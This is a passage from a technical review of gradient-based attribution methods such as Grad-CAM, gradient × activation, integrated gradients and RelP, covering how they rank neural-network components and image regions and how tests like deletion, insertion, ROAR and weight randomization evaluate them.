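Their other requirement, conservation, is that the contributions of all the channels should add up to the class score. Their method, XGrad-CAM, approximates both by averaging the gradient with more weight where the channel is more active:

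$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{p,q}A^k_{pq}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

For the earlier channel with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and gradients (1, −1, −1, −1), Grad-CAM's weight of −0.5 implies that removing the channel would raise the class score by 2. XGrad-CAM's weight of 1 gives the correct drop of 4. For the channel with activations (4, 4, 0, 0), XGrad-CAM's weight is 0, which is also correct. XGrad-CAM's weight times the channel's total activation always equals the signed sum of gradient × activation, so the method corrects Grad-CAM's averaging error while still using one weight per channel.

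The correction doesn't remove errors from nonlinear layers. Fu and colleagues' published code confirms that in ReLU networks, the products of gradient and activation at any layer add up to the class score, apart from a bias term. But each product can still be a wrong estimate of how much the score would drop if that component were removed. If the score is ReLU(a − b) with a = 3 and b = 2, the products are 3 and −2, which add up to the score of 1. Setting a to 0 lowers the score only from 1 to 0, a third of the predicted drop. Satisfying this conservation property is therefore weak evidence that a method ranks channels correctly.

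### Attention heads

Michel and colleagues scored attention heads by the average absolute value of gradient × activation and removed the lowest-scoring ones without retraining. They could remove 20% of the heads from a translation model before performance fell noticeably, and 40% from BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing more heads made performance drop sharply.

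Ranking the heads by the measured change in performance when each was removed alone gave worse results than ranking them by gradients. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) similarly reports that pruning by a version of integrated gradients worked much better than pruning by the measured change in accuracy, and about as well as pruning by gradient × activation.

Noise probably explains part of this. Removing a single encoder head from the translation model usually changed its quality score by less than 0.15 points out of 36. Only eight heads had significant effects, so the order of the rest was largely random. A gradient score uses the loss on every example, so it registers small changes that don't alter the translation or the chosen answer. It also takes absolute values, so a head that helps on some examples and harms on others can still score high. Those effects can cancel out in the measured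 change, which may rank the same head among the first to remove.

The measured effect of removing a head also varied between data sets. Michel and colleagues removed each head and compared the damage on text similar to the training data with the damage on a different kind of text. The correlation was above 0.5, and the most important heads tended to be the same, but the agreement was far from complete.

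Normalizing the scores within each layer, as in the 2016 work on channels, is riskier for heads because some layers matter much more than others. Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in one layer of the translation model at a time. For most layers, this lowered the model's score little or not at all. The drop was 13.6 points for the last layer connecting the encoder and decoder, and at most 1.6 points for any other layer.

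*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) derives an upper limit on the damage from removing a set of heads. The limit is the sum of their gradient scores plus a term that grows with the square of the change. Removing low-scoring heads is therefore guaranteed to do little damage only while the squared term stays small, which fits the sharp drop after light pruning.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (September 2026) instead tested the top of a ranking of heads in a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to manipulate a language model. They scored each head by how far its output pushes the decision towards "attack" or "harmless", multiplied by measures of how much the head and its layer contribute to the model's internal representation.

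This influence score doesn't use gradients, but if the output stage is linear, its first factor, the push towards "attack", equals gradient × activation for the head's direct effect.

On 30,000 prompts, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.912, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Bouger and colleagues then removed the six heads that ranked highest either for correctly detected attacks or for correctly accepted harmless prompts.

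| Ranking | Fall in F1, heads for attacks | Fall in F1, heads for harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Push on the decision alone | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Contribution alone | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The largest fall was 0.015, and the combined score found the more damaging heads in only one of the two groups. Bouger and colleagues suspect that the remaining heads compensate, which is plausible because Michel and colleagues could remove far more heads from BERT with little harm. But a poor ranking could also explain the small falls. Bouger and colleagues didn't remove six random heads for comparison, so it isn't clear whether the top-ranked heads mattered more than any others.

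### Weak correlations that still find the right connections

Some researchers rank the connections between components instead of the components. A connection carries one component's output to one later component, and a researcher can patch it without changing the first component's other connections. Syed and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, a method called edge attribution patching. They compared the estimates with exact patching in the small model for documenting Python functions.

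The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), a correlation of 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. The weak correlation alone could produce that slope, because the slope equals the correlation when estimates and exact effects vary by the same amount. Several of the largest estimates were certainly too high, but the slope doesn't show that gradients generally make connections look about twice as important as they are, which is what Syed and colleagues infer from it.

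Despite the weak correlation, the ranking found the important connections well. Other researchers had already identified by hand the connections a model uses for three tasks. In two of them, gradient estimates recovered these connections better than ACDC, an automated method based on exact patching. In the task of naming who receives an object, only six connections outside the known set had estimates beyond ±0.25.

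Both results can be true because one large error can sharply lower a correlation while adding only one false positive to the shortlist. Suppose a network has 100 connections, of which five have a true effect of 10 and the rest have none. The gradient estimates for the five are 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the estimates for the others are 0, which gives an R² of 0.71. If one of the connections with no effect instead gets an estimate of 40, R² drops to 0.21, but the six highest estimates still include all five connections that matter.

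Rank correlation can also mislead when only a few components matter. Suppose 5 of 100 components matter greatly and the other 95 have tiny effects. A score that puts the five at the top and shuffles the rest at random has an expected Spearman correlation of only 0.14, because in most pairs both components are unimportant. The score still identifies all five important components, and pruning its bottom ten does little harm, provided that the tiny effects don't add up and the components aren't backups for each other.

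Exact patching of the shortlist can then remove the false positives. Syed and colleagues got better results on the documentation task when they ran ACDC on connections they had first selected using gradients.

### A benchmark for whole sets of connections

*MIB* tests such rankings on larger models. The benchmark keeps a ranking's top connections, patches all the others with activations from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's original preference for the right answer survives. It repeats this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A score of 0 is best and means the kept connections reproduce the model's preference at every size. The table shows the three pairs of language model and task on which the researchers could also run exact patching.

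| Ranking | GPT-2, recipient | Qwen-2.5, recipient | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients on the inputs, five points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Exact patching was slightly better than the gradient estimate on GPT-2 and much worse on Qwen. The benchmark's designers suggest it may have done worse because it was so slow that they used fewer examples, or because it measures each connection alone while the test patches many together. Gradient estimates also measure each connection alone, so the smaller number of examples may matter more.

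Neither reason fully explains the result on a small network that researchers had trained to use a known set of connections. Exact patching ranked a connection from that set above one outside it only 28% of the time, compared with 73% for the gradient estimate. Using too few examples should bring the figure closer to 50%, not push it below.

Integrated gradients, which here meant averaging the gradient over five points, helped less than expected from the method's theoretical advantages. The average score over all 11 combinations of language model and task was 0.07 with integrated gradients and 0.08 with a single gradient. Integrated gradients did much better on Qwen's recipient task, but a single gradient did better on three other combinations.

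Rankings of whole components scored worse than rankings of connections, with gradient estimates for components scoring 0.28 to 0.69. Keeping a component keeps all its outgoing connections, even the useless ones, and the benchmark counts them all towards the size of the set. The worse scores therefore aren't evidence that gradients estimate components less accurately.

### Why gradients suit some components better than others

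Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared gradient estimates with exact patching for different parts of the same models. They used 100 pairs of prompts from the recipient task, making the contrasting prompt in each pair by swapping the two names. They also tested their own method, relevance patching (RelP), which takes the same number of passes as the gradient estimate. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation with exact patching, first for the gradient estimate and then for RelP.

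| Model | Residual stream | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

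In most of the models, gradients were accurate for attention layers and much less accurate for the residual stream. Patching one attention layer is a fairly small change, but patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed so far at one position, and the normalization layers that follow respond very nonlinearly.

The poor results for feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small seem to come largely from the first one. It works almost as an extension of the embedding, so the rest of the network depends on its output, and replacing that output is a large change. A plot of the results shows that the gradient estimates are inaccurate for this layer, while RelP stays close to exact patching. As in the invented example above, one badly wrong estimate can bring the correlation close to zero, so a correlation of 0.20 doesn't mean that the estimates for the other 11 layers were equally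 bad.

In the backward pass, RelP treats the divisor in a normalization layer as a constant and replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, has a slope of zero at an input of about −0.75, where its output is −0.17. The gradient therefore predicts that setting the input to zero would have no effect, although it would change the output by 0.17. The ratio is 0.17/0.75 = 0.227, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct size of the change.

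This works because GELU outputs zero for an input of zero, so the ratio of output to input is the average slope between zero and the current input. Integrated gradients would find the same average by running the network at many points. The ratio is exact only for one step and an ablation to zero, but in these tests it also improved the estimates for swapping in another prompt's activations.

The kind of component still does not reliably predict how accurate a method will be. Gradients were accurate for attention layers in GPT-2 small and medium but not in GPT-2 large, and for feed-forward layers in Gemma. In Qwen2-7B, neither method's scores correlated with ablation above 0.62 for any kind of component, although RelP had reached at least 0.92 in the version with half a billion weights. All these results are for one simple task, so a method that is accurate for a model on this task could still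 be inaccurate for the same model on another.

### Neurons and the choice of examples

The best gradient-based methods can also disagree with each other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored the heads and feed-forward layers of five language models on six tasks, using both integrated gradients and RelP. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. If both had correlated above 0.83 with the exact order, they would have correlated above 0.36 with each other. On a typical example, therefore, at least one method must have had a correlation of 0.83 or lower with the exact order, even though each does well in its own tests.

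The researchers then selected the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of a task's examples. With both methods, setting these components to zero reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition for most tasks.

The top-ranked components were often needed for other tasks too, however. With integrated gradients, removing the components selected for a task lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those selected for a different task. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The sets for different tasks overlapped heavily, sharing many feed-forward layers. In one Llama model, feed-forward layers made up 4% of all components but as much as 41% of the selected set. A top-ranked layer may therefore be essential to the model without being specific to the behavior under study.

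Individual neurons showed almost the opposite pattern. Removing a task's top neurons reduced performance on that task far more than removing another task's top neurons did, but the ranking changed greatly from one example to the next. In rankings by integrated gradients, neurons that were among the top neurons in at least half the examples made up about 4% of a typical example's top neurons, compared with 89% for heads and feed-forward layers. A neuron ranking from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to which neurons matter for another, even if it perfectly predicts the effect of removing each neuron on the first prompt.

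## Testing the heatmap over the input

Most people use Grad-CAM to rank parts of an image, not parts of a network. They take the heatmap to mean that the prediction depends more on bright regions than on dark ones. Researchers test this much as they test a ranking of components, by removing regions and running the network again. They also build cases where they already know which regions matter. Grad-CAM passes some of these tests and fails others, and some of the results may reflect the smoothness of its maps more than their accuracy.

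### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with the ones that the heatmap ranks highest, and tracks the network's confidence in its original answer. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define both scores as averages over a set Q of removal levels. If p is the probability of the original answer,

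$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p(\text{image without its top } q),\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p(\text{only the top } 1-q)$$

These averages approximate the area under a curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed or restored. A good map has a low deletion score, because confidence falls early, and a high insertion score, because confidence recovers early. Suppose confidence is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 after removing the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. The deletion score is the average, 0.20. If removing pixels in random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.54, so the pixels the map ranks highest seem to matter more than most.

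The two tests can give opposite results for the same method. Zhang and McMillan compared 11 existing methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network. On both VGG16 and ResNet-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. On VGG16, it scored 0.039 for deletion and 0.098 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.102 and 0.453.

The shape of the maps probably explains much of this. Integrated gradients scores each pixel separately, and its high scores tend to be scattered, whereas Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid into smooth patches. Deleting scattered pixels covers the picture in specks, and confidence may collapse only because the training data contained no such pictures. Restoring scattered pixels to an empty image gives the network little it can recognize, even if those pixels are informative.

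Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are replaced comes from the network's unfamiliarity with altered images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

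The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score and tried three replacements on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Their own method scored 0.466 with zeros, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with a blurred copy of the image. RISE, which ranks regions by running the network on many randomly masked copies of the image, scored 0.267, 0.266 and 0.198. Integrated gradients came last with all three replacements. The order of the methods can therefore stay the same even when their scores change a lot.

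### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to tell whether accuracy drops because information is missing or because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with an average color, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels held information that it couldn't find elsewhere in the images.

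Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the 12 useless features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made that ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

On photographs, three popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network). Two methods that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did much better. The study didn't include Grad-CAM, but two other papers tested it with ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in both *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained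 Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). In the 2021 paper, removing 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients left accuracy unchanged.

The 2021 researchers suspected that Grad-CAM slightly outscored their own method because its maps were smooth. When they smoothed their own maps, the scores rose to about Grad-CAM's level. A likely reason is that neighboring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from their surroundings but not a large patch. Removing a solid patch may therefore hurt the retrained network more than removing the same number of scattered pixels, even if the original network never relied on the patch.

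A random choice of pixels is thus an unfair control for Grad-CAM with or without retraining. The random specks do too much damage without retraining, which makes Grad-CAM look worse than it is, and too little with retraining, which makes it look better than it is. A fairer control would use similarly shaped regions, such as those in the Grad-CAM map of a different photograph.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with retraining. The shape of the removed area leaks information, which strongly affects the results. Suppose a map marks a bird exactly. Cutting the bird out leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognize birds by the shape of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a perfect map look useless. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the gaps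 with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. ROAD needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurry maps still score better on both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, so if it raises the score, the increase may come from the map's shape. But blurring can also average away noise and make the map more accurate, so a higher score doesn't prove that the test is flawed.

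Another limitation of ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmap. If the original network relied on a bird's head and the retrained one can recognize the bird by its wings, accuracy stays high even though the heatmap was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged accuracy can mean either that the removed pixels were uninformative or that other pixels held the same information.

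### Randomizing the weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculated the maps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared the maps with those from normally trained networks.

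Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed in each. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation to get finer detail, failed because its maps stayed the same when the weights were random. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation as essentially edge detectors. They outline a bird because it has edges, even when the network has learned nothing about birds.

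Grad-CAM passed less clearly on structural similarity, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, which compares local patterns of brightness. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least, close to those of the two guided methods. This may be because smooth maps have little fine structure to lose.

Critics have also disputed the test itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes their objection that the results depend on the choice of images. In a photograph of one object against a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object because there is little else to respond to. The critics' version of the test combines several objects in each image, so a map has to highlight the right one. Guided backpropagation, which failed the original test, passed this version.

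*Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that passing is only a minimum requirement. A method could use a network's weights only to seed a random-number generator and fill the map with the resulting numbers. It would pass because its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but the maps would be pure noise.

### Regions that can't affect the output

In a stricter test, researchers build a network that can't use part of the image and check whether the map leaves that part dark. For *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a variant of VGG16 on ImageNet after cutting the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last convolutional grid. Each position in that grid responds to a wide area of the image, so the remaining five rows still covered all but the bottom 24%, which had no influence on the output. The network's top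 five predictions included the right answer 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the cut.

They then made 200 test images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind mostly or entirely in the invisible strip. To measure how bright the strip was in the heatmap, they divided the square root of its summed squared values by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct heatmap would score zero, and a uniformly bright one would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on images spliced from two photographs and 21.6% on computer-generated ones.

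Ablation-CAM scored almost the same, at 21.0% and 20.8%. It weights each channel by the measured effect of removing it, so inaccurate gradients can't explain its error. The error comes from using a single weight for a channel's whole grid. A channel that responds to fur gets a positive weight because of the fur in the visible part, and the map then highlights every other place where the channel responds to fur.

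HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, scored exactly zero because the gradients are zero in the disconnected rows. But its maps were dark over the bottom 61% of the image, including a large area that could affect the network's output. HiResCAM correctly identifies which grid positions the network uses, but stretching the grid over the photograph doesn't show which parts of the photograph influence those positions.

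Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that this can happen in a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one linear layer. The linear layer ignores the bottom half of the grid, and all the other weights are random with standard deviation τ. If the network has V channels, the average Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

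where m is the patch of the image that the position responds to, and h × w and h′ × w′ are the grid's sizes before and after pooling. With more than 20 channels, the bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, even in the half that the network ignores. This is less surprising than it sounds. With random weights, the sum over channels is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the average has to be positive. The trained network is stronger evidence.

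A region can also affect a network's raw output without affecting its prediction. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studied networks that output a vector but use only its direction as the prediction. In the paper's artificial images, the left half determined the direction and the right half determined only the length, which the final step discards. A version of Grad-CAM that used gradients of the raw output put 72% of its total score on the right half when the direction was in three dimensions, and about 50% when it was in two. When it used gradients of the direction instead, it put less than 0.1% on that half.

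The two halves passed through separate parts of the network. When one network processed both halves together, the choice of target changed the result by less than one percentage point, so the extreme error may be rare in ordinary networks. It is still the same kind of mistake as crediting a component for raising every class score equally.

### Testing the maps of a plant-disease classifier

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, ran several of these tests on one network and got conflicting results. The network has only about 290,000 weights and identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.52% accuracy. All the photographs have a uniform background, so the network might have learned to rely on it and could then fail in a real field. The Grad-CAM maps were brightest on the leaves, and the researchers conclude that the predictions rest on diseased tissue.

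The weight test randomized the output layers and the last of the network's four stages, and the maps became almost uniform. Grad-CAM therefore passed, but it was almost certain to pass because it takes its activations from the randomized stage.

They also measured deletion and insertion on 200 images, and used 50 images for a control that removed or restored pixels in random order.

| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
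|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Both methods did worse than random order on deletion and slightly better on insertion. Mandal and colleagues attribute the deletion result to the leaf filling most of the picture, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue for the network to recognize. They consider insertion the more informative test for such images.

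A further explanation is that the deletion and insertion tests must have used different replacements for missing pixels. With the same replacement, deleting a random 30% of the pixels and inserting a random 70% would produce the same kind of image. The two areas for random order should then be about equal, but they were 0.225 and 0.902. Deletion probably used black, as is common, although the paper mentions only a blurred replacement.

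If so, random deletion covered the leaf in black specks. This network is sensitive to that kind of damage. In a separate test, the strongest level of random noise reduced its accuracy to 20%. Insertion starts from a blurred image, and the network is robust to blur, with accuracy above 90% at four of the five levels tested. That would explain why even random insertion scored 0.902.

The deletion result is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM is worse than random order, and the insertion result is equally weak evidence that it is better. In the insertion test, a solid patch of sharp leaf is probably easier to recognize than scattered sharp pixels, wherever the patch is. Grad-CAM's lead over random order in that test is also only 0.030, and the control covered 50 images.

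Mandal and colleagues also masked each image with its map. Confidence fell by 41.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% with Grad-CAM++. They say this measure favors the maps over the control but report no figure for the control.

A simpler way to find out whether the network relies on the background would be to replace the background with soil or other plants and measure the accuracy again, which wouldn't require a heatmap.

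### Maps optimized for the test

A map can also be optimized specifically to score well on the test. Zhang and McMillan searched for the maps with the highest insertion scores. For each photograph, they adjusted a series of masks until the visible parts raised the class score as much as possible. The resulting maps were fragmented and noisy but scored far higher than Grad-CAM's.

To find out how the masked images produced such high confidence, they removed channels from the network's last convolutional block. Using the intact photograph, they removed one channel at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the prediction's probability most, until that probability fell below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test without those channels. If a map's score depends on the channels the network uses for the intact photograph, the score should drop substantially.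 Each cell in the table gives the result for VGG16, then for ResNet-50.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Share of insertion score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.563 | 0.102 / 0.139 | 39% / 43% |
| RISE | 0.431 / 0.480 | 0.103 / 0.125 | 36% / 38% |
| Optimized for insertion | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.185 / 0.207 | 79% / 82% |
| Optimized with a constraint | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.117 / 0.121 | 36% / 42% |

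The optimized maps kept about 80% of their scores without the channels that normally support the prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting: the masked image leads to the right answer through different internal features. Removing the same number of random channels barely changed any of the scores. Grad-CAM did much better on this test than the optimized maps. Its use of activations from the last convolutional layer doesn't fully explain this, since RISE looks only at inputs and outputs and did about equally well.

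Part of the difference might come from saturation. The optimization pushes the class score as high as it can, so the probability could stay high even if losing the channels lowered the score considerably. But other evidence also points to rerouting. With an all-black image instead of a photograph, the optimization still made convolutional networks predict a requested class in 93% to 100% of cases. Since the procedure works without a photograph, it is very unlikely that its maps show the evidence in one.

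The constrained version blocks any adjustment that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact photograph. Its success rate on black images was at most 0.1%, and it still scored better than Grad-CAM on insertion. But the channel test also has limits. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan removed image patches instead of channels, and the optimized maps kept 45% of their scores, about the same as two established methods.

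The optimized maps had poor deletion scores, so testing both insertion and deletion would have given some warning. Møller and colleagues optimize for both. They train a second network to rank the pixels of any image. During training, they keep a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replace the rest with zeros, noise or blur, and adjust the second network so that the original prediction stays as confident as possible.

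Across four image classifiers, the average insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.494 for this method, 0.422 for RISE and 0.390 for Grad-CAM++. The comparison didn't include plain Grad-CAM. The method's lead is unsurprising because it optimizes this measure, and it ranked only fifth on VGG16. It also passed weight randomization, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between maps from the original and randomized networks. These tests don't measure internal channels, so they can't rule out rerouting. Rerouting may be less likely here because the second network has to rank new images without further optimization.

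### Setting negative gradients to zero

LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before adding up the channels, whereas Grad-CAM applies its ReLU only after adding them. Bin Zaqy and Bent compared the two on networks that estimate the time of day from photographs of plants. They blacked out the top-ranked 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured how many hours the prediction moved on average. A larger shift means the pixels the map ranked highest mattered more to the prediction.

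| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNetV2-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| LayerCAM | 5.06 | 4.45 | 3.53 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.16 | 7.06 | 6.34 | 8.43 |

LayerCAM moved the prediction about three hours further than Grad-CAM on the three convolutional networks but did slightly worse on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The improvement must come from when each method removes negative values, because these convolutional networks have the same gradient at every position of a channel's last grid, so averaging it makes no difference. Grad-CAM lets channels with opposite signs cancel at each position, while LayerCAM keeps all the positive ones. The target was the sum of two coordinates that encode the time, so a negative gradient matters as much as a positive one.

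Component scores should still include negative gradients. A heatmap only has to show where something matters, but opposing effects also have to cancel in a component's score.

The test is also unusually easy for maps that mark the plant. Almost 90% of each photograph was already black, and blacking out a black pixel changes nothing. If a map ranked all the non-black pixels first, the picture would be almost empty after the first or second step, even though the map hadn't shown which part of the plant the network used. Coarse Grad-CAM patches may score worse because they include so much background. The results come from a single trained copy of each network.

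### The impossibility theorems

Certain types of method cannot answer some questions, however well they do on these tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods such as integrated gradients, whose scores are complete (they add up to the total change in output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores).

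Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, among sufficiently flexible models, a feature's score gives no information about how the output responds to small changes in the feature, because any score can occur with any local behavior. For example, suppose two models each have a single feature. Model A is f(x) = x, and model B rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of zero, any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 at x = 1 in both models. But a small increase from x = 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a higher income would improve their chance of a loan can't find out from the score alone. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, in such cases, a test that uses only the scores can do no better than guessing.

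The theorem doesn't apply directly to Grad-CAM, which is neither complete nor linear because of its ReLU. The theorem also concerns a different question from ablation. In the example, setting x to zero lowers both outputs by 1, as the score predicts. The plain gradient is right about small changes but wrong about the effect of removing x from B. With several features, even a complete score can be wrong about removal.

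*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that linear attribution can't represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, so the problem isn't limited to complicated models. Scoring the group as a whole solves it, much as removing several components together reveals redundancy that single removals miss.

### From heatmaps to component rankings

A Grad-CAM heatmap can correctly show which part of an image a prediction depends on without identifying which components matter. Suppose two channels both detect a cat's face and either one is enough for the prediction. Deleting the face from the photograph changes the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights the face passes the test, but removing either channel alone has no effect. The heatmap doesn't show this redundancy because it adds the channels together.

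A heatmap can also fail to show an essential channel. If a channel has the same activation at every position, it adds the same amount everywhere on the map. If the map is positive everywhere, rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 subtracts that amount, so the map looks the same with or without the channel. Removing the channel from the network could still change the prediction.

A heatmap can be poor even when the component scores are correct. Ablation-CAM highlighted the invisible strip even though it had measured the exact effect of removing each channel. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) introduces a network that computes each class's score, before normalization, by averaging a set of channels reserved for that class. Gradient × activation therefore gives the exact effect of removing any of those channels on that score, and the average of the channels' grids is identical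 to the Grad-CAM map. Even so, these maps did worse than methods that mask parts of the image in tests that removed pixels.

Heatmap tests also usually cover only the last convolutional layer, where gradients are often exact. A good result on that layer provides no evidence about a ranking that compares early layers with late ones.

The designs of these tests are more useful for component rankings than their results. Researchers could recalculate a ranking after randomizing the network's weights. If block scores also fell with depth in an untrained copy of JMP-L, the ranking would probably reflect the network's architecture more than anything it had learned.

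Another test could be to add a block that can't affect the output and check that it scores zero. Gradient × activation passes because the block's gradient is zero, but a ranking by weight size would give it a nonzero score. A harder test for gradients would be a block that affects the output only through a saturated unit.

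## Deciding when to rely on the ranking

A gradient ranking estimates something that a researcher could measure by ablation, so it makes sense to work out how long the ablation would take. Ablating a few dozen blocks usually takes minutes, which leaves little reason to rely on an estimate.

### What each ranking costs

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient score needs the equivalent of about three forward passes per example, however many components the network has. Removing n components one at a time takes n forward passes per example. That is about twice as much computation as the gradient score for six components and about 33 times as much for 100.

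Even the larger figure can be practical. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested 319 pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B in 384 seconds on one graphics processor, using about 4,000 tokens of text for each. At that rate, testing the removal of each of the model's 32 blocks in turn would take about 40 seconds. With 100 blocks of the same size, each run would take about three times as long, so testing all 100 removals would take about six minutes. JMP-L processes 19.1 structures per second, so testing six removals on 1,000 structures each would take about five minutes.

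These times are short enough to allow for more data. In 13 of 17 settings, the best set of layers to remove on Su and colleagues' small sample was also the best on fresh text. Using four times as much text for the 32 blocks would still take under three minutes.

With thousands of components, the choice between gradient scores and ablation depends on how often the researcher needs a new ranking. Suppose a computer runs VGG-16 on 1,000 images per second. Removing each of the 4,224 channels in turn and testing on 1,000 images takes 70 minutes, which is reasonable for a single ranking. But someone who removes half the channels, 100 at a time, and re-ranks the rest before each step needs up to 19 hours. Gradient scores for the same 21 steps take about a minute. If the network is retraining between steps, the computer is already calculating gradients, so the scores add almost no computation.

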